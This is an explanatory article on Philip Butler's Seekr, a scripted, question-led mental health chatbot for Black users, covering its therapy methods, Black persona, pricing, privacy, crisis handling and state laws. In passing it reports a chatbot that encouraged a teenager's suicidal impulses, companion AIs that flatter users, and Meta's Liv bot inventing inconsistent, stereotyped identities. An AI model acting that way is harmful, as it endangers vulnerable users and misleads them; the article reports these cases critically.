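# Philip Butler's Seekr Project and culturally grounded chatbots for Black users

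## What Seekr is, who made it and what it is meant to do

Seekr is a chatbot for mental health and self-reflection. Philip Butler, a theologian at Iliff School of Theology in Denver, built it for Black users and gave it a Black identity. It mostly asks the user questions, drawing on Internal Family Systems, a talking therapy that treats the mind as a set of "parts" and a calm core "Self" that can listen to them. It runs as an iPhone app, and the wider effort around it is called the Seekr Project.

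In the App Store listing, *Seekr bot*, the developer addresses people who have no interest in therapy, people who do not feel ready for it, people between therapy sessions, and therapists. The listing presents the app as a discreet place for Black people to practice self-compassion while their communities contend with stigma about mental health. The app is unrelated to Seekr Technologies, a Virginia company that markets its Seekr AI products to federal agencies, and to an app of daily rituals for women, listed on the App Store as *Seekr*.

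Almost everything public about Butler's chatbot comes from Butler, institutions connected with him, or that store listing. These sources document his aims well, but his factual claims need checking against other sources.

### Butler and the ideas behind the project

Butler, called Reed-Butler in Religion News Service's *Philip Reed-Butler, Black AI and the future of healing*, grew up in Germantown, Maryland, and was interested in science from an early age. He studied at Morehouse College and Candler School of Theology, both in Atlanta, before doing a doctorate in California, according to Claremont School of Theology's alumni profile, *Interest in Artificial Intelligence Paves Future for CST Alumnus*. He started teaching at Iliff School of Theology in early 2020. Iliff's *Philip Butler* page now lists him as associate professor of theology and Black post-human artificial intelligence systems,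 and he directs the school's AI Institute.

The title is easier to understand alongside Butler's first book, *Black Transhuman Liberation Theology* (2019). Butler defines transhumanism as any use of technology to augment people's psychological, intellectual or physical capabilities. Liberation theology judges religious ideas by what they do for oppressed people. Butler wants to join the two on behalf of Black people, but he thinks existing transhumanism is poorly suited to this. According to Jacob Boss's review of the book in Reading Religion, Butler objects that mainstream transhumanists claim to speak for everyone, expect technology to make racism disappear, build on racist strands of science and philosophy, and ignore African innovation.

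Butler defines technology and spirituality very broadly. He counts rice cultivation as technology, along with the pacemaker that kept his grandmother alive for ten years. In his later usage, spirituality is whatever a person does regularly, because habits show what people believe better than what they say they believe. A chatbot that someone opens every evening for a few minutes of self-questioning is therefore both a technology and a spiritual practice. Boss quotes him as putting Black spiritual practices "on the table of critique and empirical analysis" in the book, and by that standard a chatbot that guides people through introspection should be examined in the same way. Boss also asks Butler to engage with critics who warn that contemplative practices can harm some people's mental health, a concern that is relevant to Seekr too.

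Butler carries two convictions from the book into the project. The first is that Black people who only consume technology will always receive "somebody else's future", as he told Simon in *Heaven in the Here and Now* in 2024. He doesn't attribute this to a lack of imagination, noting that many Black Americans reach the internet through a phone and have no laptop, and that writing software on a phone is hard. The second is that technology can serve liberation, which for Butler includes holding a person together inwardly under the strain of repeated racial violence, so that the work of change can continue.

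When Butler was a student, he saw a preview at a movie theater that raised the question of what the world would look like in 80 years. He realized that he had no answer but wanted a say in it. He was also doing his doctoral coursework during the years when Trayvon Martin, Freddie Gray and Sandra Bland died, and he decided that research on neuroscience and spirituality had to be useful to the people he came from.

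### From a location device to a "Black AI"

Seekr began as part of Butler's dissertation at Claremont. In *An Interview with Dr. Philip Butler*, he told Griese in 2022 that the first plan was a geolocation device to help people stay connected to their "spiritual center" wherever they went. While working on it, Butler and those around him saw that they could easily make a chatbot from there, and they made one.

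While talking with the bot, Butler noticed that it sounded like him, a Black man from Maryland. He mentioned this to a friend, who suggested that perhaps it was a Black AI, and Butler immediately agreed. He thought this mattered because other assistants already had a race, though nobody announced it. To him, Siri and Alexa spoke with the cadence of a white standard, and his bot differed only in that people could hear its origin.

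Butler wanted to make technology for Black people from the outset, but he recognized the bot's own Black identity only after he had built the bot. He then chose to develop that identity.

### The shortage of Black practitioners

The Claremont profile presents Seekr as a response to a shortage of mental health professionals. Fewer than 4% of practitioners are Black, and Butler argues that there would not be enough professionals to help if all Black people took up therapy as a normal part of life.

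The 4% figure matches only older data on psychologists. Black Health's *Mental Health Treatment for Black Adults* (2026), a compilation of official statistics, gives 4% as the Black share of active US psychologists in 2016. By 2023 the share was 5.5%, according to The Seattle Medium's *Psych Association Under Pressure Ends Diversity Requirements*. The Association of Black Psychologists' *Black Mental Health Workforce* page gives 2% for psychiatrists, 7% for marriage and family counselors, 11% for professional counselors and 22% for social workers. Data USA's newer figures, for 2024, are higher, at 8.1% in *Clinical and counseling psychologists*, which uses a wider definition of the profession, and 17.5% in *Mental health counselors*.

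A rough overall figure comes from applying the Association of Black Psychologists' percentages to the federal headcounts in the National Center for Health Workforce Analysis' *State of the Behavioral Health Workforce, 2025* (2025). By this estimate, about 7% of psychologists, psychiatrists, marriage and family therapists and mental health counselors combined are Black. Adding social workers, by far the largest group, raises the figure to about 16%, though many social workers do no therapy. Both estimates indicate that "fewer than 4% of practitioners" is too low.

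Butler's claim is better supported for the doctoral-level professions. The CUNY Institute for State & Local Governance's *I Want to be the Help that I Never Received* (2024) reports that Black people make up 5% of practicing psychologists and 14% of the population. His thought experiment about everyone seeking therapy at once also holds, although it would hold for any group of Americans. The National Center for Health Workforce Analysis reports that about 40% of the population lives in an area with an official shortage of mental health professionals, that the average wait for services is 48 days, and that six in ten psychologists take no new patients.

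### Who gets treatment

The gap in treatment is large even without the 4% figure. The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), the federal agency that runs the main national survey on the subject, defines treatment to include therapy, medication, hospital care, telehealth and care in jail. By that measure, 38.5% of Black adults with a mental illness received treatment in 2024, compared with 57.9% of white adults, according to SAMHSA's *Mental Health Treatment among People Who Had a Mental Health Condition* (2025). After the agency adjusted for age, sex, education, region, type of county and poverty level, Black adults still had about half the odds of white adults of receiving treatment.

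For 2025, Black Health gives 40.5% for Black adults and 50.9% for all adults. The rise from 38.5% is not evidence of progress. SAMHSA's *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases* page warns that changes to the treatment questions in mid-2024 make the two years' figures incomparable. Nor does lower need account for the gap, since both percentages cover only people with a mental illness. (The illness itself was somewhat less common among Black adults in 2025, at 17.2% against 20.6% nationally.)

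Butler's remedy for the cost of therapy is a cheap app. He also points out that people who want to train in Internal Family Systems face a waiting list of a year or two, so the therapy is scarce as well as expensive. Among adults of all races with a mental illness who felt they needed care and did not get it, 65% named cost as a main reason. But of the 29.5 million adults with a mental illness who went without treatment in 2024, only about 6.1 million reported an unmet need for it. The rest may have been coping, distrustful or put off by stigma, and a lower price alone would not reach them. The racial gap also remains after adjusting for poverty, which weakly suggests that cost is not the only barrier, since poverty level is a rough measure of what a person can pay. This gives some support to Butler's decision to address people who are not interested in therapy at all.

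*Designing Digital Mental Health Tools to Support the Needs of Black Adults* (Popowski, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) studied 25 Black adults who had experience of depression or anxiety and were not in treatment. The participants discussed their lives and their views of technology in a pseudonymous online group for 24 days, and for 18 days they also received automated texts that taught ways to cope. Twenty-two said racism and mental health stigma severely damaged their mental health and left them few places to talk about it. Twenty-three found texting a convenient way to learn coping techniques.

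Some of them argued strongly for changes: material that centers Black experience, a space free of judgment, and links to formal treatment for those who want it. These requests closely match Seekr's design. Only part of the group made them, though, and nearly everyone was already content with texting as a format. Twenty of the 25 participants were women and 22 came through social media advertisements, so the study is better evidence that this demand exists than of how common it is.

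### Near goals and distant ones

According to the Claremont School of Theology profile, Seekr's immediate purpose is to give Black people an affordable, culturally relevant conversational tool that they can easily reach. Butler's larger hopes are that people will use it for "self-healing" and that it will lead more of them toward therapy.

The route into therapy is the least visible of these aims in the product. The App Store listing includes the chat, a "mind map" that stores past conversations, and badges, streaks and graphs that track use, but no directory of therapists. A user might still move toward therapy because the app had made inner work familiar, but might also put it off because the app is a cheap and private alternative.

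In the long term, Butler would like to connect Seekr to therapists, local healers, doulas (who support women through pregnancy and birth) and Black businesses. He imagines these connections growing into an "ecosystem" in which Black people govern themselves locally and eventually use their own data across platforms as they see fit. He also hopes to reproduce the model for other cultures in the "global majority", a term for the world's non-white peoples.

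Butler's ideas about data come from his work at Iliff. According to the Henry Luce Foundation, the institute's 80/20 project is compiling a collection of images that matches the world's population, which it puts at 80% non-white. The aim is to audit and improve facial recognition systems that make more errors on darker skin. People in the images can label themselves. Butler also links a data-ownership plan to the project. He regards data as labor, so he believes the people who produce it should own it. A neighborhood, for example, might pool its data to pay for a park or a recreation center.

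### Scripts, generative models and cultural grounding

The term "AI" covers two very different ways of building a chatbot. One is a dialogue tree, in which a person writes the conversation in advance and the user's answers determine which line comes next. If the program first asks whether the user feels tense or tired, the writer has already prepared a follow-up for each answer. A large tree can offer many paths, so conversations can differ, but regular users will see the same sentences again. The writer can check every line before anyone sees it, but the program has no fitting reply to something the writer did not foresee.

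Instead of following such a script, a generative model composes each reply a word or piece of a word at a time, choosing what plausibly comes next given the conversation so far. It does this using statistical patterns learned from large amounts of text during training. It can respond to almost anything a user types, but nobody has read the reply beforehand, and it may be false, or harmful to someone in distress.

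Seekr was scripted in 2022, when Butler described it to Griese as a "complex dialog tree" that did not yet rely on natural language processing. Iliff School of Theology's current page, *Iliff Artificial Intelligence Institute*, connects the Seekr Project with generative AI, but this describes what the project explores, not necessarily how the app works. The page also presents Introspect, a separate open-source agent for mental health support that is clearly generative. It retrieves passages from therapeutic literature and bases its replies on them.

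The other distinction is between culturally adapted and culturally grounded tools. Cultural adaptation means changing an existing treatment or tool to fit a community. *Eri, Your AI Therapy Guide* (Arki, 2026) describes Erinma Arki's student project, a chatbot that offers racialized users exercises from a culturally adapted form of cognitive behavioral therapy, then recommends therapists they can see in person. Popowski and colleagues also took this approach when they gave Black adults an existing text-message program and asked how to improve it. The makers of a culturally grounded chatbot build its language, assumptions and content around one community's experience from the beginning, rather than adapting a general version.

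Developers who adapt an existing treatment keep its core and can claim some support from any evidence for the original, but they may also carry over assumptions that do not suit the new users. Developers who start from the community can question those assumptions, but they have to show from scratch that the result works.

Butler clearly describes Seekr as a culturally grounded chatbot. He says it "centers Black experiences" and understands itself as someone who has had a Black experience. Its voice fits that description because a Black author wrote it for Black users, although he named it as Black only afterward. The therapy fits less well, because Internal Family Systems and Seekr's two other methods are existing treatments for people in general that Butler recast in a Black voice.

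## How the chatbot was built: therapy methods, conversation and Black identity

### Internal Family Systems

According to the App Store listing, Seekr mainly uses Internal Family Systems (IFS) and also draws on cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) and narrative psychology. Butler told Griese that he values IFS because it is "non-pathologizing". It lets people recognize everything going on inside them without holding them to one rigid version of themselves.

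IFS therapists assume that no part of a person is bad, according to an outline of the model by the Center for Self Leadership. Each part wants something good for the person, even when its methods do harm. Young parts called exiles hold the pain of old traumas. Managers try to stop that pain from surfacing by keeping the person in control, for example through constant striving. Firefighters react once the pain has surfaced, sometimes with drinking, binge eating or self-harm. The goal is for the Self to lead and the parts to advise, and the therapist doesn't try to get rid of any part.

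PESI UK's *6 Step IFS Therapy Process to Jumpstart Healing*, a guide from a company that trains therapists, describes an exercise. The person finds a part, often by noticing a sensation in the body, then focuses on it and describes how it looks or how close it feels. The therapist asks how the person feels toward the part. Curiosity or compassion probably comes from the Self, while annoyance means a second part has stepped in, and the therapist asks that part to relax or to explain what it wants known. Once the annoyance has eased, the person gets to know the original part by asking how it got its job and what it would rather be doing. Finally, they ask what it fears would happen if it stopped doing that job.

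This invented example, which is not Seekr's script, shows how a chatbot might run the exercise. A woman opens the app after a meeting in which a colleague kept talking over her. The chatbot asks what needs her attention, and she answers that her jaw is tight. When it asks how she feels toward the tightness, she says she is sick of it. The chatbot asks whether the part that is sick of it would step back for a minute. She tries and finds she is a little curious. It then asks what the tight jaw is afraid would happen if it let go, and she writes, "I'd say something and they'd call me angry." The chatbot asks what she would like that part to know. She thanks it for looking out for her and tells it she can decide for herself when to speak.

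Most of these questions make sense regardless of the user's previous answer, so IFS suits a program with limited understanding. The Center for Self Leadership says one strength of the model is that clients provide the material and the therapist doesn't need to have all the ideas. The difficult step is judging whether the Self is answering. Even therapists commonly mistake a part for the Self, according to the same outline, and a program that offers "curious" and "annoyed" as choices has to rely on the user's own report.

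The exercise covers only the first phase of treatment, which *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems in the treatment of posttraumatic stress* (Ally, Veltz and colleagues, 2026) calls "unblending". In the second, "unburdening", the person revisits traumatic memories in imagination. The Center for Self Leadership warns therapists against working with an exile too early and tells them to find out about dangerous firefighters beforehand. An app is poorly suited to judging when to start or identifying those firefighters, so unblending is the safer phase to automate. Butler doesn't say in his public accounts whether Seekr stops at unblending.

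IFS can also account for racism as a cause of distress. Ally and colleagues describe parts as products of personal history, earlier generations and social surroundings. A Black user's constant watchfulness at work can then be understood as protection that once made sense, or still does. But because IFS focuses on the user's inner life, it can also make a hostile workplace seem like a problem among the user's parts. The Center for Self Leadership tells therapists to check for such obstacles in the client's circumstances, but a scripted app can do this only if someone has written the questions.

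### Cognitive behavioral therapy and narrative psychology

CBT works on the links between thoughts, feelings and behavior. The woman in the example might write down the thought "nobody here respects me", list the evidence for and against it, and look for a more accurate version. She might also plan a small test, such as asking a colleague to back her up at the next meeting.

Narrative psychology studies the stories people tell about their lives. At Howard University, psychologist Kamilah Woodson is building an AI platform that uses narrative therapy to help students rewrite these stories. In the example, a chatbot using this method might ask the woman what the meeting seemed to prove about her, then ask about times at work that don't fit that story.

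According to its App Store listing, Seekr switches to these methods "depending on the direction of the conversation". In a dialogue tree, that would mean certain answers lead to a branch based on CBT or narrative psychology, but neither the listing nor Butler identifies those answers.

Butler could have made CBT the main method, as Arki did with her chatbot Eri, which takes its exercises from a therapy worksheet. CBT has been researched more than IFS, and its short, well-defined tasks are easy to script. But an exercise about whether a fear is realistic can go wrong when the user has good reason to expect discrimination. A culturally adapted version like Arki's can allow for that, so the case for IFS depends more on Butler's preference for open-ended self-questioning than on CBT being unable to serve Black users.

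### A conversation written in advance

Seekr was a dialogue tree in 2022, though the introduction to Griese's interview mentions machine learning. The listing describes Seekr as "trained" in its three methods, which at that time meant that a person wrote lines based on the therapies.

If a conversation tree gives the user three choices at each of five turns, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 possible conversations. At two minutes each, a reviewer could read them all in about eight hours. Writing them can take much less time, because if each line depends only on the user's last answer, 16 lines are enough: one opening, three possible lines after each of the first four answers, and three endings. With ten turns, there would be 59,049 conversations, and reading them all would take about a year of full-time work, although a reviewer could still check every line.

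None of those conversations has a fitting reply for a user who wants to say, at the third turn, that her brother has just died. Letting her type freely would not be enough, because the program would also have to understand what she typed. Butler hasn't said how large Seekr's tree is, but a larger one would still have some of these gaps, though fewer.

The argument for accepting the gaps is safety. Psychiatric Times (2026) describes a wrongful-death lawsuit by the mother of a 14-year-old who died after a chatbot encouraged him to act on suicidal impulses. Character.AI, the company behind the chatbot, has since banned open-ended chats for users under 18. A reviewer can read every line of a tree and make sure that none encourages suicide, but can't guarantee that a normally harmless line is safe in every context. For example, "What would happen if you let go?" means something different to someone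 who is suicidal.

Users also notice the repetition. Butler has Seekr tell them in the first conversation that the app is meant to be a ritual, so they should expect a certain rhythm to recur. This fits his view of spirituality as regular practice. People repeat prayers without expecting new words, and an IFS question can bring a different answer each evening. Repetition is harder to justify when someone comes to talk about a particular event and gets the same sentences as last week. Butler seems to have regarded the tree as a stage in Seekr's development, since he said that Seekr did not rely on natural language processing "at the moment".

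### Butler's case for generative AI

By early 2025 Butler was arguing for a different kind of program, one built on generative AI. His essay for the Social Science Research Council's *AI Agents, Companionship x Spiritual Augmentation* project page begins with addictive technology. People use a social media platform, feel rewarded and come back, and over time this feedback loop shapes them. Butler thinks generative AI could use similar loops to strengthen spiritual practice. He uses "spiritual augmentation" to mean shortening the time it takes for a practice to go beyond repetition and change the nervous system. A generative companion could help by responding to a person's life as it unfolds, which a fixed script can't do.

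Butler compares such a companion to an idea from Haitian Vodou that he takes from the scholar Kyrah Malika Daniels. In her account, a person has several kinds of soul. One of them, the *wonsinyon*, can be understood as the voices of the people in that person's circle, who help shape who they become. Butler suggests that AI could join those voices. Its influence would depend on how much weight the person gave it, and its data would limit what it could offer. He sees it working alongside therapists and spiritual guides.

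In the essay, Butler hypothesizes about faster spiritual change but reports no measurements of it. He also misstates a supporting figure, writing that combining AI with a clinician's help makes positive outcomes nearly 20% more likely. The study he cites, by Ashish Sharma and colleagues, tested AI suggestions for peer supporters who were not clinicians. The increase was in the empathy of their messages, and the study did not measure whether the people they helped got better.

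Butler warns that chatbots can exploit people, and cites a young man's suicide in 2024 after a relationship with one, apparently the Character.AI case. The forum's closing essay, the Social Science Research Council's *Navigating Human Agency, Uniqueness, and the Integration of Spiritual Practices*, adds that companies could exploit what users reveal about their spiritual lives, and that a chatbot companion involved in someone's decisions could reduce their autonomy.

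In the essay, Butler says the Iliff AI Institute has been building a generative agent that reflects Black cultures. The agent uses Seekr's three therapies plus "motivational inquiry", but he doesn't call it Seekr. The institute says Introspect, its separate generative agent, can detect a crisis and escalate automatically. The latest release note in Seekr's App Store listing, for version 1.6, lists only a subscription fix. No source shows that the released app has moved from a dialogue tree to a generative model.

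### Questions and pushback

Butler contrasts Seekr with the bot in Shine, another wellness app. He says Shine's bot tells users what is going on with them and then recommends something, while Seekr asks questions and leaves the answers to the user. He assumes that people already know everything about themselves and need time to listen. He takes the same approach to teaching and theology. He tells students he wants to ask them questions that never leave them, and he told Simon that theology for him means asking what people are afraid to ask.

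Butler calls his technical approach "precision over prediction". While working on a model that used past data to predict what might happen, he came to think that the data would be better used to produce a question. For example, instead of using a user's sleep records to forecast a bad day, a program could use them to ask what has been keeping her up. By precision, he means fitting the data to a particular town, neighborhood or group of people, whereas a predictive system might apply one data set to everyone.

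Reflecting on a chatbot's questions won't tell a new mother that her symptoms belong to a treatable illness. Arki's chatbot fills this gap by linking to in-person services. A question-led app could add the same links without changing how it converses with users.

The Henry Luce Foundation calls Seekr a "contemplative companion" that will attempt realistic conversations with "pushback, honesty, and compassion" instead of pandering to users. Companion apps often lack pushback. In Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026), Alex Cardinell, who runs the companion app Nomi.AI, calls AI models' tendency to affirm whatever users tell them the hardest problem in the field. A dialogue tree largely avoids this problem because its lines don't drift toward the user's opinions over a long conversation. But it can't challenge a specific claim unless its writer anticipated it. Seekr's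 pushback probably has to come from general questions that make users reconsider, such as what a protective part of them fears.

It is also hard to see how the chatbot could challenge people who already know everything about themselves. IFS partly answers this, because a frightened or angry part of a person may be mistaken even if the Self knows better. The chatbot can then challenge that part and leave the final judgment to the user. A generative version of Seekr could challenge particular statements, but its developers would have to deal with the flattery that Cardinell describes.

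### A Black voice

Butler describes Siri and Alexa as white women in their original form. Users can now choose other voices, but he still finds a white standard in the assistants' cadence and their uniform way of doing things.

Mother Jones' *Hey Siri—Why Don't You Understand More People Like Me?* reported that Siri had accents from India, Ireland and South Africa, among other places, but none of the four main assistants offered a regional or ethnic American accent or African American English. The only partial exception was a temporary guest voice by the comedian Issa Rae. Apple gave American users a choice of four Siri voices in April 2021, according to *Siri, you've changed! Acoustic properties and racialized judgments of voice assistants* (2023). *Sociophonetic Variation and Human Interaction With "AI"-Based Systems* (Holliday, 2024) reports that listeners make racial judgments about digital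 assistants, so a voice is not neutral to listeners just because its race is unstated.

Butler wanted Seekr's speech and behavior to connect to "Black culture, Black tempos" and Black modes of embodiment. By embodiment he means how people live in and through their bodies, including how they express gender and sexuality. He hopes that Black users will see themselves in Seekr and feel that someone on the other end knows what it is to live in a Black body. He gives no sample lines, and the App Store listing describes a chat without mentioning a spoken voice. In writing, rhythm and pace have to come from word choice, sentence length and the order of the questions.

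The evidence for giving a chatbot a Black voice is better for speech than for text. *Finding A Voice* (2025) found that text chatbots using African American English did no better than standard ones, even among people who speak it, but that participants preferred an African American voice in spoken conversations. The participants judged other people's conversations and didn't talk to the chatbots themselves, so the result may not hold for someone who uses Seekr every evening.

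Reactions to written dialect also vary widely. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), some participants thought an AI agent that used African American English sounded like a prank or mocked Black people, and one objected to "not speaking with an actual Black person". Another said its answers "felt more like me talking". Leaving the dialect out has drawbacks too. For *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), Basoah and Cunningham interviewed and observed 13 Black Americans using AI writing tools, and participants found it hurtful and alienating when the tools failed to recognize common names or corrected African American expressions.

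Seekr's Black identity doesn't have to depend on dialect. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) defines African American English as a variety that many, but not all, African Americans use. A chatbot could write in standard English and still draw on shared cultural knowledge, such as why a Black user might worry about sounding angry at work. Butler's emphasis on cadence suggests that he wants Seekr to have both the knowledge and the sound.

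### Stereotypes and the missing body

Seekr has no body, and nobody has ever treated it as Black in a shop or at a traffic stop. Wiseman (2025) makes a more general version of this objection in *Generative AI Cannot Replace a Spiritual Companion or Spiritual Advisor*, arguing that spiritual companionship requires two beings with bodies and involves more than exchanging text. The objection is especially awkward for Butler because he emphasizes the body so much in his own work.

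A persona can also reduce a varied people to a stereotype. One documented case is FN Meka, a virtual rapper that looked like a Black male cyborg. The Quietus' *Capitol Drops AI Rapper Following Racial Stereotyping Backlash* identifies its creators as Anthony Martini, who is white, and Brandon Le, who is Asian. A real person supplied the voice, and the creators used AI for the lyrics and instrumentals, according to The Fader's *Animated rapper FN Meka dropped from Capitol Records* (2022). The character had more than 10 million TikTok followers when Capitol Records signed it in August 2022.

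Critics soon pointed to racial slurs in the lyrics and an Instagram post that showed a police officer beating the character in a jail cell. The activist group Industry Blackout called FN Meka "an amalgamation of gross stereotypes" (Hearing, 2022, *Capitol Records forced to drop its artificial-intelligence-created rapper after just one week*). Capitol dropped the character within days of releasing its single and apologized for not asking enough questions about the creative process.

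Meta's chatbot Liv is closer to Seekr in form. Liv introduced itself as a "proud Black queer mama of two" to the columnist Karen Attiah, who described the exchange in NPR's *Why critics say Meta's chatbot is 'digital blackface'* (2025). When Attiah asked how it celebrated its African American heritage, Liv mentioned Juneteenth, Kwanzaa, collard greens and fried chicken. It told her its father was Black but told another user it came from an Italian American family. Attiah worried that people struggling with their own identity could become attached to such a bot.

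A scripted Seekr can at least be consistent in what it says about itself. It also differs from FN Meka because Butler, a Black man, wrote it for Black users and drew on his own way of talking. His authorship also helps make up for Seekr's lack of a body. Readers can recognize their lives in a character in a novel, who has no body either, because the author knew what to write. Seekr can pass on what Butler knows about living as a Black man, although the claim that the software itself has had a Black experience is not literally true.

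Black authorship alone doesn't prevent stereotypes, and Attiah doubts that hiring more Black creators to make better Black bots is the answer. Butler's best reply is that "there is no singular mode of Blackness", as he writes in his Social Science Research Council essay. He says the right response to someone who mentions "the Black experience" is to ask which one. He plans to collect the dialects of Black people in different cities and regions so that future agents don't use one dialect everywhere. The Iliff AI Institute also has a language model based on more than 120 years of Black literature, with separate voices for four historical periods.

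These plans answer the objection better than the app does. Seekr began with the speech of one man from Maryland, so it may not sound familiar to a woman in Mississippi or a Haitian American teenager. Howard University's *A Tool for All* describes how researcher Lucretia Williams's team worked with Google to record about 600 hours of Black speakers from around the country for voice recognition. The researchers met with the communities and paid the participants, and Howard owns the recordings. The project won't produce a therapist's script, but a developer could use the same approach to find out which of Seekr's lines sound right to which users.

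A generative Seekr could vary its voice from user to user, but Butler would no longer write each sentence. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, compared text from three language models with the speech and tweets of people who use African American English, and found that the models reproduced stereotypes about African Americans. Asking a general model to sound Black would therefore risk the caricature that Butler avoided by writing the lines himself.

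## Release, safeguards, use and press coverage

### From the web to the App Store

Seekr was available on the web before it became an iPhone app. In the 2022 interview, Butler told Griese that a web version had been running for "the last few years" and that people had been beta testing the new release for a couple of months. In March of that year, Drew University's *Drew Hosts Technology x People* (2022) reported that every student in one course at its theological school already had a subscription, through a grant for bringing science into seminaries.

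Butler said Apple's App Store reviewers kept sending Seekr back. He found the process strenuous but welcomed it because he thought the corrections improved the product. He hoped to release the app for iPhone and Android within weeks but wasn't sure of the date.

The App Store still offered the iPhone version in January 2026, with SPRAUTO LLC as the seller. The listing gives no date for the latest release, version 1.6, so it is unclear when the app was last updated.

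The Android version seems never to have been released. The listing is labeled "Only for iPhone", and Google Play appears to have no entry for Seekr. This limits the project's reach because, as Butler points out, many Black Americans have a phone but no laptop. Android phones are generally cheaper than iPhones, so the people with the least money are the least likely to be able to install Seekr.

### What it costs

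The app is free to download. A subscription costs $4.49 a month or $39.99 a year, and lifetime access costs $499.99. The developer calls the annual plan a "chat subscription", so payment probably unlocks the conversations, but it's unclear from the listing how much a user can do for free.

Butler told Griese that Seekr provides Internal Family Systems to Black people "in an incredibly low cost manner", which is fair compared with private therapy. A therapy session in the United States commonly costs $100 to $200 without insurance, which would pay for at least two years of Seekr. The saving is much smaller for someone whose insurance covers most of a session, and the low price does not make Seekr a substitute for a therapist.

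The lifetime plan is harder to recommend. It costs as much as 12.5 years of the annual plan, and Seekr has been on the App Store for less than half that time. A buyer would save money only if the developer maintains the app into the late 2030s.

Most new users would do best to pay by the month. Crisis Now, which covers mental health crisis care, cites research finding that only 4% of people who download a mental health app still use it 15 days later. Someone who stops using Seekr after two weeks will have spent $4.49 on the monthly plan or $39.99 on the annual one. The annual plan is cheaper only for people who subscribe for at least nine months.

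### Streaks and badges

Seekr tracks how often users talk to it, with badges for their total conversations, a "connective energy gauge" for their current streak, and a weekly graph that compares one day with another. Another feature, "personal space", is the only one of these that concerns a user's state of mind. It apparently tracks how users relate to themselves over time, though the developer doesn't explain how.

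Measuring attendance is reasonable because most people abandon these apps within days, and an introspective practice can't help someone who has stopped doing it. Rewards for regular use also suit Butler's idea of Seekr as a ritual.

The app's streaks and graph fit Butler's hope of leading people toward therapy much less well. A man might talk to Seekr every night for two months, decide he is ready for therapy, and find a therapist he likes. If he then spends some evenings thinking about his sessions instead of opening the app, his streak ends and his graph drops, so the app shows the outcome Butler wanted as a lapse. Another user who taps through the questions half asleep keeps his streak, because the app counts conversations whether or not he reflects during them.

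The developer could fix much of this with small changes to Seekr, such as awarding a badge for contacting a therapist or letting users log a therapy session as a day of practice.

### Privacy and age

According to the privacy details SPRAUTO supplied for the listing, the app may collect usage data linked to a user's identity. It may also collect health and fitness data, contact information, user content, identifiers, "sensitive info" and diagnostics, all of which the company says are not linked to identity.

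Some of this is difficult to interpret. Contact information usually identifies somebody. The mind map records every conversation, which in this app could include memories of abuse or complaints about a named employer, but the listing doesn't specify whether those records stay on the phone or go to a server. SPRAUTO may well store names and conversations separately, and it refers users to a privacy policy. Still, Butler argues that people should own the data they produce, so one would expect the store page to explain in plain words where conversations are kept and how to delete them.

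The app has an age rating of 4+, the lowest on the App Store. Apple's ratings mainly concern content such as violence and sex, which Seekr presumably lacks. Nothing in the listing indicates that the app's exercises were designed for young children, though a parent could easily mistake the rating for advice that the app suits them.

### What happens when a user mentions suicide

The listing doesn't describe what Seekr does if a user mentions suicide. The app may have a safeguard, such as a hotline number in the first conversation, but people can't find that out before they download it. A button on every screen that calls 988, the national suicide and crisis line, would be a simple precaution and would require no AI.

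Kamilah Woodson's app for Howard University students is called both Epiphany and Kamilah 2.0. If a student mentions self-harm or harming others, the app connects them to a person in real time, according to *Howard University Researcher Kamilah Woodson Develops A.I.-Powered Platform to Expand Mental Health*, an article in The Dig, the university's own news site. Woodson says certain "unsafe words" trigger an alert and students must share their location in case of an emergency. She planned to beta test the app until July 2026, license it to institutions from September and offer it to individuals in 2027.

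This arrangement also has drawbacks. A list of words can miss a student who hints at suicide without using any of them, and can raise an alarm over a song lyric. The app also works with university security, so a student who distrusts campus police might tell it less. Seekr's discretion could appeal to that student, but an app can be discreet and still show a hotline number, and the Howard plan at least gives someone the job of responding.

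Butler's institute has addressed the problem in Introspect, its separate generative agent, which appeared on the Iliff AI Institute page between June and September 2026.

### State laws

Colorado, where the institute is based, passed two relevant laws in 2026. One restricts AI in psychotherapy. Governor Jared Polis signed it on June 3, according to FastDemocracy's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026). Licensed professionals may not let an AI system hold therapeutic conversations with clients unless the professional takes part in real time, according to the official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026). A Colorado therapist who assigned Seekr to a client as homework could therefore violate this law.

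The law may also affect the developer. An earlier version of the bill, as summarized by the Colorado General Assembly, prohibited companies from offering psychotherapy to the public except through a licensed professional. It exempted self-help and wellness tools that don't diagnose or treat disorders and that clearly tell users they are no substitute for clinical care. Under that version, the developer could reasonably argue that Seekr is a self-help tool, but it advertises three kinds of psychotherapy and includes no such disclaimer in the listing.

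Colorado's other law covers conversational AI more widely and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI and have a protocol for responding to certain users at risk, according to Healthier Colorado's *Colorado Now Has the Strongest Conversational AI Child Safety Law* (2026). They must also take steps to determine users' ages, according to Wilson's *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* (2026). Many of the provisions concern children, including, according to the Colorado House Democrats, a ban on rewards that encourage engagement. If the law covers Seekr, the app's badges and streaks could become a legal problem as well as a design problem, especially because the app is rated 4+.

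*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts eleven other states with comparable laws on companion chatbots. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force. Most of the 12 laws apply only to chatbots with human-like traits, which a chatbot that presents itself as having lived a Black life probably has. *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a guide from an app maker, also lists laws aimed at AI therapy or mental health chatbots in Illinois, Nevada, Utah, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont. Whether each state's law covers Seekr depends largely on whether its definition of AI includes scripted programs. Butler might argue that a definition excludes them, but he would lose most of that defense if he moved Seekr to a generative model.

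### Who has used it

In January 2026 the App Store showed three ratings for Seekr, averaging five out of five stars. A copy of the App Store page from two months earlier includes two written reviews. One reviewer wrote only, "I'm his son and it's great." The other praised the app as "Black brilliance embodied in an app".

These ratings are not evidence that Seekr improves mental health. Only three people left them, at least one of whom appears to be related to the developer, and neither review describes a change in the writer's life. People who quit after a few days or felt worse may not have left a rating. The ratings are also a poor measure of how many people have used Seekr, because most people never rate the apps they use and the web version had its own users.

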